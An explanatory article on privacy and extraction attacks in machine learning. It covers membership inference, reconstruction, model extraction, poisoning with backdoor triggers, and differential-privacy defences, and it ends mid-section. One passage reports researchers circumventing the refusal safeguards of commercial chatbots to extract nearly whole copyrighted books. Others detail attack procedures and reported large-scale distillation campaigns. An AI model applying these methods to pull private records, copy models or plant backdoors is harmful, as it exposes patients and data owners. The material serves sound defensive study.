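# How the number of data owners and models changes privacy and extraction risk in machine learning

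## What counts as a data owner and a model, and what can leak?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the program does well on example data, and the data leave traces in them. An outsider who queries the finished model can sometimes tell whose records were used to train it, recover pieces of those records, or build a working copy of the model. Anyone who supplies part of the training data can also change what the model does.

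Who counts as an insider depends on how the work is organised, particularly on how many parties own the training data and how many models are trained on it. Having one or several of each gives four settings. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) proposes a taxonomy based on these settings and assigns attacks and defences to each.

### One hospital, four arrangements

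Suppose a hospital uses its 10,000 labelled chest X-rays to train a model that detects pneumonia, and lets its doctors query the model. This setting has one data owner and one model. If the hospital uses the same images to train a second model that measures the heart and a third that predicts how long a patient will stay, there is still one owner, but there are three models.

Suppose next that five hospitals want a better pneumonia model than any of them could train alone, but privacy law keeps them from exchanging images. They can use federated learning. Each hospital uses its own images to compute an update to a shared set of parameters, then sends that update to a coordinating server. The server averages the five updates and returns the result for another round. In this case, several owners train one model. If each hospital then adapts the joint model to its own scanners and patients and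 keeps the adapted version, there are several owners and several models.

A data owner, such as the hospital, controls a training dataset and decides how to use it. The patient in the X-ray is a data subject, the person a record describes, and she usually has little say in what the hospital trains. A model owner controls a trained model and decides who may use it. *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020) distinguishes model owners from data owners because the party that owns a model may not own the data used to train it. For example, the hospital might give its images to a software company that trains the model. The survey also includes model consumers, who use the model through an interface, and adversaries, who may have no more access than an ordinary consumer.

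The number of owners does not determine where the data are stored. Five hospitals could also copy all their images into one central database, and Rigaki and Garcia class this as centralised learning however many owners contributed. The operator of a server that holds everyone's images has very different opportunities to snoop from the operator of a server that receives only parameter updates, even though both cases have five owners.

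### The taxonomy and its table

Luqman and colleagues adapted Michael Flynn's 1966 classification of computers, which sorts machines by how many instruction streams and data streams they process at once. They replaced instruction streams with models and data streams with separately owned datasets. The four resulting categories are Single Data Single Model (SDSM), Single Data Multiple Model (SDMM), Multiple Data Single Model (MDSM) and Multiple Data Multiple Model (MDMM).

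In their examples, a logistics firm that trains one model on data from all its vehicles is a single owner, because it controls every machine involved. One owner with several models covers multi-task learning, in which models for related tasks share a dataset, and transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to a new task. Their example of transfer learning is an Alzheimer's detector built from a network first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. For several owners and one model, they cite Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns from many users' typing to predict the next word, and BrainTorrent, a system for training a brain-scan model across medical centres. For several owners and several models, they cite personalised federated learning, where every participant ends up with a fine-tuned version of a global model.

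They then mapped attacks and defences onto the settings. In condensed form the mapping looks like this, with n and m standing for any number of parties:

| Setting | Data owners | Model owners | Attacks listed | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one model | 1 | 1 | Model inversion, model reconstruction, model extraction | Encryption in transit, computing on encrypted data, trusted execution environments |
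| One owner, several models | 1 | n | Identical to the row above | Identical to the row above |
| Several owners, one model | n | 1 | All of the above; also inference of class representatives, statistical properties and attributes, reconstruction of training inputs and labels, membership inference, data poisoning | All of the above; also differential privacy and symmetric-key cryptography |
| Several owners, several models | n | m ≤ n | All of the above; also model poisoning and backdoors | Same defences as for several owners and one model |

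(A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off region of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read.)

In the table by Luqman and colleagues, every attack listed for a single data owner falls under model privacy, and the attacks and defences are the same for one model as for several. A hospital that is the only data owner would find warnings about theft of its model, but no mention of differential privacy or of membership inference, in which an attacker establishes that a particular patient was in the training set. Membership inference and data poisoning appear only when there is more than one data owner. Luqman and colleagues use the example of a phone keyboard, in which a developer worried about membership inference looks up the row for several owners and one model and finds cryptography and differential privacy listed as possible defences.

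The single-owner rows do include one attack on the data, model inversion. Luqman and colleagues list it under attacks on the model, but they describe it as an attempt to infer training data from a model's answers and confidence scores.

The taxonomy is also unclear about whether it counts models or model owners. Its text describes a single data owner who creates several models and retains ownership of all of them, but its table lists n model owners for the same setting. The difference affects risk. A hospital that keeps three models behind its own login, which fits only the text, can limit what any outsider sees of them together. If it instead sells them to three different clinics, which fits only the table, each clinic may hold a full copy of one model.

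Data subjects are not owners in this scheme. One hospital with 50,000 patients therefore counts as one owner, and five hospitals with 10,000 patients each count as five, though the same number of people could be exposed. A patient may also have X-rays at two of the five hospitals, in which case two owners hold that person's data. With the phone keyboard, the owner and the subject are usually the same person, but the messages also mention other people.

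### What an attacker can learn, copy or corrupt

Different surveys use different names for the attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) published a terminology meant to standardise these names, and most of the definitions below agree with it.

Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. This can reveal sensitive information when the training records have something in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare lung disease, someone who learns that a neighbour's X-ray was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

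Property inference reveals a fact about the training dataset as a whole. Rigaki and Garcia give the example of learning the ratio of women to men in a patient dataset where sex was neither a recorded attribute nor a label. A hospital's rival might want to know what share of its patients come from a wealthy district. The attack can succeed without identifying any patient, so the secret it reveals is often the data owner's.

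Reconstruction means recovering the content of training records from a model, its updates or its outputs. A full reconstruction recovers a whole record, such as an X-ray. A partial one may recover a single field, such as a patient's HIV status, for an attacker who already knows her age and postcode. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, lists that case separately as attribute inference. Model inversion, as NIST uses the term, gives a weaker result, an image typical of a class. For the class "pneumonia", that image would resemble many patients' X-rays without matching any of them. But if a class consists of one person's photographs, as in face recognition, the typical image is a likeness of that person.

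Training-data extraction is a form of reconstruction in which a generative model outputs text or images it memorised during training. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a language model on old discharge letters (trains an existing model further on them), the right prompt could make the model output a real letter, including the patient's name.

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour without its owner's consent. An attacker could send the pneumonia model thousands of X-rays, record its answers, and train a substitute on them. Rigaki and Garcia distinguish a substitute that does the task equally well from one that reproduces the original's decisions as closely as possible, including its mistakes. The closer copy is more useful for further attacks because the attacker can study it for as long as they like. NIST therefore treats extraction as a step that often leads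 to other attacks.

Unlike attacks that only extract information, poisoning changes the training data or the model. In data poisoning, a dishonest contributor adds or alters training records, for example by relabelling pneumonia images as healthy. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the parameters directly. This is easy to attempt in federated learning, because each hospital contributes a parameter update and nobody else sees the images behind it. Either method can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except when an X-ray contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner, and then returns a diagnosis the attacker chose. Poisoning can also help with privacy attacks. NIST cites work in which attackers inferred a dataset's properties more effectively after poisoning part of it.

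### Access, and how to score an attack

How much an attacker can learn depends on what he can see. With black-box access, he sees only the model's outputs, such as "pneumonia, 93%" for an X-ray he submits. With white-box access, he also sees the model's parameters. Intermediate levels of access are possible, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, so the meaning of a "white-box" result depends on the definition used.

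The number of data owners directly affects access to the model. Duddu and colleagues give a paid online prediction service as the standard case of black-box access and federated learning as the standard case of white-box access. For example, a hospital that joins a federation receives the shared parameters every round because it cannot train without them.

Researchers measure membership inference with a game. In the version used in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker must say which it is. In practice, an attack gives each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above a chosen threshold a member. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also mislabels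 more non-members.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members the attack finds at one strict threshold, where it mislabels almost no non-members as members.

Carlini and colleagues argue that averages of any kind hide whether an attack can identify some people with confidence. They compare an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first seriously harms the privacy of one person in a thousand. They also found the problem in an experiment, in which they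 trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tried a simple attack that looks only at the size of the model's error on each image. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members, and only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members were members. It was good at recognising images that had *not* been in the training set. *ImpMIA* (2025) reported two attacks on CIFAR-10 with almost the same AUC, about 0.81, one of which failed at low false-positive rates.

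A true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured, and that rate varies between papers. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) fixes it at 1%, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) at 0.1%. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false positives when many non-members are tested. Suppose an attack on the hospital's model finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it is tried on the 10,000 patients in the training set and 10,000 others, it flags 500 members and 10 non-members, so nearly everyone it flags is a member. If it is tried on the same 10,000 patients and a million other residents of the city, it flags the same 500 members and 1,000 non-members, so two-thirds of the people it flags are not members.

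### Differential privacy and composition

Scores of this kind describe the attacks someone has tried. Differential privacy sets a limit on attacks nobody has thought of yet. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve chance, usually because the developer adds random noise to each training step. Write M for the procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one unit, for instance the hospital's X-rays with and without one particular image. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

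Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Training would therefore have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that image. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the image can change that likelihood, and smaller values mean more privacy. Delta (δ) allows a small probability of failure, typically one in a million or less. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called "pure". At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10% chance without the image has at most a 27% chance with it.

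Differential privacy protects the unit by which D and D′ differ, called the privacy unit, which may be a record, a person or an owner's whole dataset. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the definition is meaningful only if removing a unit removes everything that contains its information, but that standard practice treats a single record as the unit. For example, if a patient has ten X-rays in the dataset and each image is protected by pure differential privacy at ε = 0.5, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 5, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to about 148.

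Epsilon limits how accurate a membership attack can be. When member and non-member are equally likely beforehand, no attack can be right more often than (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With a negligible δ, this limit is about 73% at ε = 1 and above 99.9% at ε = 10, which is close to no guarantee. Values near 10 are nevertheless common in deep learning, and Kulynych and colleagues think they protect more than the limit suggests, because it assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target's and doesn't account for how hard the guess was to begin with. They analysed the state-level data of the 2020 US census, released at ε = 10.6. A standard analysis allows an attacker to improve on the baseline by more than 99 percentage points, while their tighter bound allows 52. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the tighter bound allows an improvement of less than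 a thousandth of a point.

The guarantee covers membership inference and reconstruction, since both depend on what one unit of data contributed. It does not cover model extraction, as NIST points out, because the noise protects the data, and an attacker can still copy and use the noisy model. NIST also cites several failed attempts to prevent property inference this way. Removing one patient out of 10,000 hardly changes the share of women in the data, so hiding each patient's contribution does not hide that share.

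When the same data go into more than one release, the releases can together disclose private information even if each is harmless alone. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and regularly sees how many staff are receiving prenatal care. If the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the two counts together disclose her pregnancy.

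Composition is the rule for adding up such losses. In its basic form, if k procedures run independently on the same data with pure guarantees ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k, then their combined outputs have the guarantee ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k. Because the procedures draw their noise independently, the probability of a particular combination of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Adding or removing one unit changes the jth probability by a factor of at most e^εⱼ, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k).

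If the hospital with three models trains each at ε = 1, someone who sees one model can correctly guess whether a record was in its training data at most 73% of the time. For someone who sees all three, the combined ε is 3 and the limit rises to 95%. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to train each model at ε = 1/3, which would add more noise and probably make the diagnoses worse.

Steinke proves that this sum can't be improved in general for pure guarantees, but the worst case is rare. In his example, which adds noise to k separate counts, it occurs only when all k noise values are positive, which has probability 1/2^k. Accepting a small δ lets us ignore such outcomes, and the total then grows more slowly than the number of releases.

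## What can be learned from one model trained by one owner?

A hospital may train its pneumonia model alone, keep the X-rays on its own machines, and let outsiders only submit images and read the model's answers. Those answers are all that membership inference needs, although Luqman and colleagues do not list the attack for this setting. Answers can also be enough for model extraction and, if a model generates text, for training-data extraction.

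### Why training records stand out

During training, the computer measures the model's error, called the loss, on each record and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The finished model therefore tends to have a lower loss on its training records than on similar new ones.

The size of this difference varies from record to record, as Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*. An ordinary X-ray of a healthy chest resembles hundreds of others, so the model would classify it correctly whether or not it was in the training set. But if an X-ray shows a rare chest deformity, a model that has not trained on it will probably classify it wrongly, while a model that has trained on it many times may have memorised the right answer. Unusual patients are therefore the easiest to identify as members of the training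 set.

The simplest attack labels a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. But the loss can also be low because the record is easy, which is why Carlini and colleagues found no members at a strict threshold when they tried this attack on CIFAR-10. A better attack has to estimate how well a model would do on the record without having trained on it.

### Comparing the target with reference models

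Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) makes that estimate by experiment. The attacker collects X-rays from a similar population and trains many reference models on random subsets of them, imitating the hospital's architecture and training method as closely as he can. He includes the target record in about half of the training sets. He then runs every reference model on the record and notes each model's confidence p in the correct label.

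It is convenient to convert each confidence into a score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% confidence and about 3 at 95%. The attacker now has one group of scores from models that trained on the record ("in") and another from models that did not ("out"). He fits a normal curve to each group, with means μ and standard deviations σ. Finally he submits the record to the hospital's model and calculates how much more likely its score is under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve. The logarithm of that ratio is

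Λ = ln(σ_out/σ_in) + (s − μ_out)²/(2σ_out²) − (s − μ_in)²/(2σ_in²).

Here is an invented example with two X-rays, both of which the hospital's model classifies correctly with 94% confidence:

| | Unusual X-ray | Ordinary X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| "Out" models: mean score (standard deviation) | 0 (1.0) | 3.0 (0.5) |
| "In" models: mean score (standard deviation) | 3.0 (0.5) | 3.2 (0.5) |
| Score from the hospital's model | 2.75 | 2.75 |
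| Likelihood ratio | about 77 | about 0.76 |

For the unusual image, Λ = 0.69 + 3.78 − 0.13 ≈ 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 77, so the hospital's answer is about 77 times more likely if the image was in the training set than if it was not. For the ordinary image, the same answer is very weak evidence that the image was not in the training set. An attack based on loss alone could not distinguish the two images.

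The probability that the patient was in the training set depends on the attacker's initial estimate as well as the ratio of 77. An attacker who started at 50% should now be about 99% sure, while one who started at 1% should be only about 44% sure.

The method takes a lot of computation because training each reference model requires about as much as training the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls this retraining the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine privacy audits. Some newer attacks need only one or two reference models. An owner who only wants to know how exposed a model is may not need any, since the owner already has the training records and unseen test records. Dodd and colleagues measured what share of the unseen records had a higher loss than nearly all the training records. Across ten image-classifier architectures and four datasets,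 this share predicted LiRA's true-positive rate (at a 0.1% false-positive rate) with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points.

### Extracting memorised text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training increases the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. If training has raised these probabilities close to 1 throughout a passage, the model outputs the rest of the passage when given its opening words.

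The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces exactly the other 50. A model is unlikely to pass by luck. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and each correct token has a probability of 90%, it will complete the passage about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

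Extraction is easiest from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because the attacker can read the probabilities the model gives to tokens and control how it picks them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that models in Meta's Llama 3 family had memorised some books about ten times more extensively than the researchers' initial worst-case estimates. The researchers also reconstructed a highly memorised book by giving a model one short passage from it and letting the model continue.

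Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its parameters and train it to refuse some requests, and they may also filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked for the rest. If the first answer roughly matched the real text, they kept asking the model to continue. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced, counting only long passages that matched nearly word for word.

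Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

These are the most striking results. The researchers tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, chosen mainly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the whole text of two of the books. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four companies. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

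### Why membership inference can fail where extraction succeeds

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, often does little better than guessing on large pretrained language models, even though some models can reproduce a novel.

The AUCs of about 0.8 that some papers report are unreliable, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Those papers used text published after the model's training cutoff as non-members, so an attack could do well just by recognising newer text. When members and non-members come from the same source, attacks that use less compute often barely beat chance.

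Those attacks used no reference models, so they may have been too weak. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew the training sets at random from collections of up to 100 million pieces of web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models. In their main experiment, each model was trained on its text once, as is common in large training runs. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. For the largest model it was 0.553, not far above guessing. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

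The two findings are compatible because membership inference depends on how much the model would change if one particular copy of a text were missing from its training data, while extraction depends only on how probable the text is under the trained model.

A famous novel probably appears many times in web-scale training data, as full copies, excerpts and quotations. Together, these can make the text probable enough to extract, but removing any one of them would change the model very little. Dodd and colleagues similarly argue that when near-duplicates of a record already determine how the model behaves on it, including the record has little detectable effect. A forum post that appears only once may change the model slightly, but usually far too little for the model to reproduce the post. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and the success of membership inference.

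The choice of texts also matters, because Ahmed and colleagues looked for books that a model was likely to have memorised, while the AUCs describe random web text. The AUCs also come from a model with 1 billion parameters, a seventieth of the number in Llama 3.1 70B, and commercial models may behave differently.

Attacks may work better on the hospital's image model than they did on language models, because the image model will probably train on the same 10,000 X-rays many times. Dodd and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 50 to 200 passes over the data, and found that training changed the classifiers' behaviour on individual records much more than it changed that of GPT-2 models. Repetition makes a difference in language models as well. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744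 after two passes over half of it.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Some attackers want the model and have no interest in the records. If the model is simple enough, they can calculate its parameters exactly. Take a classifier that computes the probability p of pneumonia from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, by the rule

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

An attacker who sets both measurements to zero and gets the answer 12% knows that b is about −2. If setting only x₁ to 1 gives 18%, the left side has risen to about −1.5, so w₁ is about 0.5. If setting only x₂ to 1 gives 27%, w₂ is about 1. The attacker has now copied the model with three queries, and would need 1,001 for a classifier of this type with 1,000 measurements. Early extraction attacks copied simple classifiers in this way.

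Large neural networks have too many parameters and too complicated a structure for this shortcut. The attacker instead trains a substitute on the original's answers. With language models this is called distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The student doesn't obtain the teacher's parameters, but it can learn many of the teacher's skills for much less than developing them independently would cost.

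In 2026 several AI companies reported that competitors were using distillation to copy their models on a large scale. Google described a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

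By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) described an operation that had been trying since early July to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

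Most of the public evidence about who copied the models comes from the companies that own them. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and other technical traces. OpenAI linked part of its case to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six developers, five of which also appear in Anthropic's September report.

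The distillers particularly wanted the reasoning that a model generates before its final answer, because it shows a student model how to work through a problem. In OpenAI's comparison, students trained on a teacher's full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students trained on summaries of the reasoning and the final answers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

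These campaigns also exposed people whose data was not in the teacher's training set. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude to generate training material. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. Whether a student also picks up private information from its teacher's training data is a separate question, best discussed with other derived models.

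### Defences and what they cost

Luqman and colleagues recommend encryption and trusted execution environments for a single owner with a single model. These stop outsiders from reading the data or parameters directly, but not from learning about them through the model's answers, which the owner has to release for the model to be useful.

Differentially private training limits what the answers can reveal about any one record. The usual method changes how the computer uses gradients, which are the directions and sizes of the parameter changes that the training data call for. Each step works as follows:

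1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation zC. The number z is called the noise multiplier.
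4. Divide by the expected batch size B and use the result to update the parameters.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

Clipping ensures that no record can move the sum by more than C, so the noise can hide each record's effect. Without clipping, one very unusual X-ray could change the sum too much for the noise to hide. The developer then uses composition to add up the privacy loss over all the steps. Random batches reduce this total because any given record is absent from most of them.

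Clipping gradients and adding noise make the model less accurate and increase the computation needed to train it. Clipping discards information from the records that are hardest to learn, which may be the rare cases a doctor most needs help with. The noise makes every update less precise. A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, but computing and clipping a separate gradient for each record in a very large batch takes a lot of hardware.

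The largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start is VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Google researchers described its training in *VaultGemma* (2025). They used 2,048 specialised chips and 100,000 training steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise multiplier was about 0.61, so after dividing by the batch size, the noise in each coordinate was roughly a millionth of the clipping limit. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma to study private pretraining. It used a model with 6 billion parameters for private fine-tuning, which does not protect the original training data.

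VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

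Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the training data and older methods of the Gemma 2 generation.

In return, the researchers detected no memorisation when they ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples, though they detected it in every ordinary Gemma model they tested. The formal guarantee is ε = 2 with a tiny δ, which limits a membership guess to about 88% accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely.

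But that guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person's information may appear in several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Under the basic rule for adding ε values, seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of 14, which is almost no guarantee.

Removing duplicates takes less computation and targets the repetition that makes text easy to extract. But exact matching misses copies with small edits, and searching a huge dataset for near-duplicates takes more computation. Developers also repeat some material on purpose, as the VaultGemma researchers did when they sampled documents from some sources more often because of differences in quality. And removing duplicates does not protect a record that was already unique. By Dodd and colleagues' reasoning, it could even make the one remaining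 copy of a duplicated record easier to identify as part of the training data, since no near-duplicates would be left to hide its effect.

An owner can also restrict what the model outputs. If the hospital's model answers "pneumonia" without a percentage, an attacker can no longer solve for a simple classifier's parameters with one query per parameter, and has a weaker signal for membership inference. But doctors also lose a useful measure of certainty. Hiding probabilities does not prevent attackers from extracting memorised text, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered whole books without seeing any probabilities.

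The companies now defend against distillation mainly by restricting access to reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have each measured how well their own defences work. OpenAI said in November 2026 that attempts to steal reasoning in its internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%.

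Defenses against distillation can harm ordinary customers. Anthropic's detection software flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

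Query limits work best when an attacker has only one account. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, so a limit low enough to stop them could also have affected many legitimate customers. The companies therefore look for groups of accounts that act together. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has closed thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of such accounts in a week. Anthropic asks users it finds suspicious to verify their identity.

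The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* (2026) reports that many Chinese developers switched to distilling Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

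## Why do several models trained on the same data reveal more than one?

A hospital that limits the answers of its pneumonia model may still release its heart and length-of-stay models, which were trained on the same X-rays. An attacker who can query all three gets three pieces of evidence about every patient. Yet the taxonomy by Luqman and colleagues lists the same attacks and defences for one model as for several.

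The evidence that a record was in the training data differs between models because a record that is ordinary for one task can be unusual for another. Suppose a patient has clear lungs and a very large heart. The pneumonia model's answer is weak evidence that it trained on her image, because clear lungs are ordinary. The heart model may get her measurement right only if it trained on her image, so a correct answer would be stronger evidence.

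In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that share a training dataset, first in theory and then by attacking sets of them, such as age, gender and race classifiers trained on the same faces.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose each of the three models gives an answer that is twice as likely if the patient was in the training data as if she was not. If the answers are independent, the attacker can multiply the likelihood ratios to get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An attacker who started at 50% would be 67% sure after querying one model and 89% sure after querying all three. One who started at 1% would reach only about 7% after querying all three.

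Independence matters because if the hospital released the same model three times under different names, all three answers would be identical and the joint ratio would still be 2.

Huang and colleagues state the argument as three theorems. They measure an attack by its advantage, which is the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. The first theorem is that releasing another model never lowers the advantage of the best possible attack, because the attacker could always ignore the new model's answers. This holds for any models, but it doesn't guarantee that the advantage rises. It also applies only to the best possible attack, and a badly designed one could do worse with answers from more models.

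The second theorem is the multiplication above, written with logarithms. If the models' signals are independent once we know whether the record is a member, their log-likelihood ratios add. In the example, each model contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the total is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. Huang and colleagues describe each contribution as non-negative, but only the average over members has to be. A single answer's contribution can be negative. If the heart model's answer were half as likely for a member as for a non-member, it would contribute −0.69 and the joint ratio would be 2.

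In practice the signals are correlated, since a blurred X-ray is hard for every model. The third theorem measures how much this limits the gain:

α = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ).

Here wᵢ is the strength of model i's leak, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the signals of models i and j, which is 1 when i and j are the same model. For three equally leaky models, we can set every w to 1, which makes the numerator 3² = 9. If every pair of different models has a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 3 (each model with itself) plus 6 × 0.5 (each pair counted in both orders), or 6. The amplification α is then 9/6 = 1.5. With no correlation, α is 9/3 = 3. With perfect correlation, it is 9/9 = 1, so the extra models add nothing.

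Correlation also limits the total. For k equal models, the formula simplifies to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten models give only 1.8, and the total stays below 2 no matter how many models are added.

When equally leaky models are combined, the squared gap between members' and non-members' scores, relative to the spread of the scores, grows by a factor of α. If the scores follow normal curves and each model alone gives an AUC of 0.65, combining three models would give an AUC of about 0.68 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.75 with no correlation.

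The formula is less reliable when some models leak much more than others, because its proof in effect assumes that every model leaks equally. The proof sets each model's average score gap between members and non-members equal to the spread of its scores, and treats this as a rescaling. But rescaling changes the gap and the spread by the same factor, so it can't make them equal if they differ.

### An attack on three models at once

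The attack that Huang and colleagues built, called PRIME, learns how to combine the signals from examples. The attacker needs a dataset that resembles the private one but shares no records with it. For faces, the attack works like this:

1. Split the attacker's own photographs into a training part and a held-out part, and train an age, a gender and a race model on the same training part. Repeat with other splits until there are five sets of these imitation models.
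2. Run every photograph through the three models of a set and record features of the answers. For age these are the prediction and two measures of its error. For gender and race they are the probabilities, the loss and measures of confidence.
3. Join the features into one list per photograph. With three models and five race categories, the list has 14 numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these lists to distinguish photographs that the imitation models trained on from photographs they did not.
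5. Query the real models with the target photograph, build the same list, and give it to the classifier.

All three tasks need the same split so that each photograph is a member for all three models or for none, as it would be with the real models.

Huang and colleagues tried the attack on four image datasets and one collection of blog posts, with three models each time:

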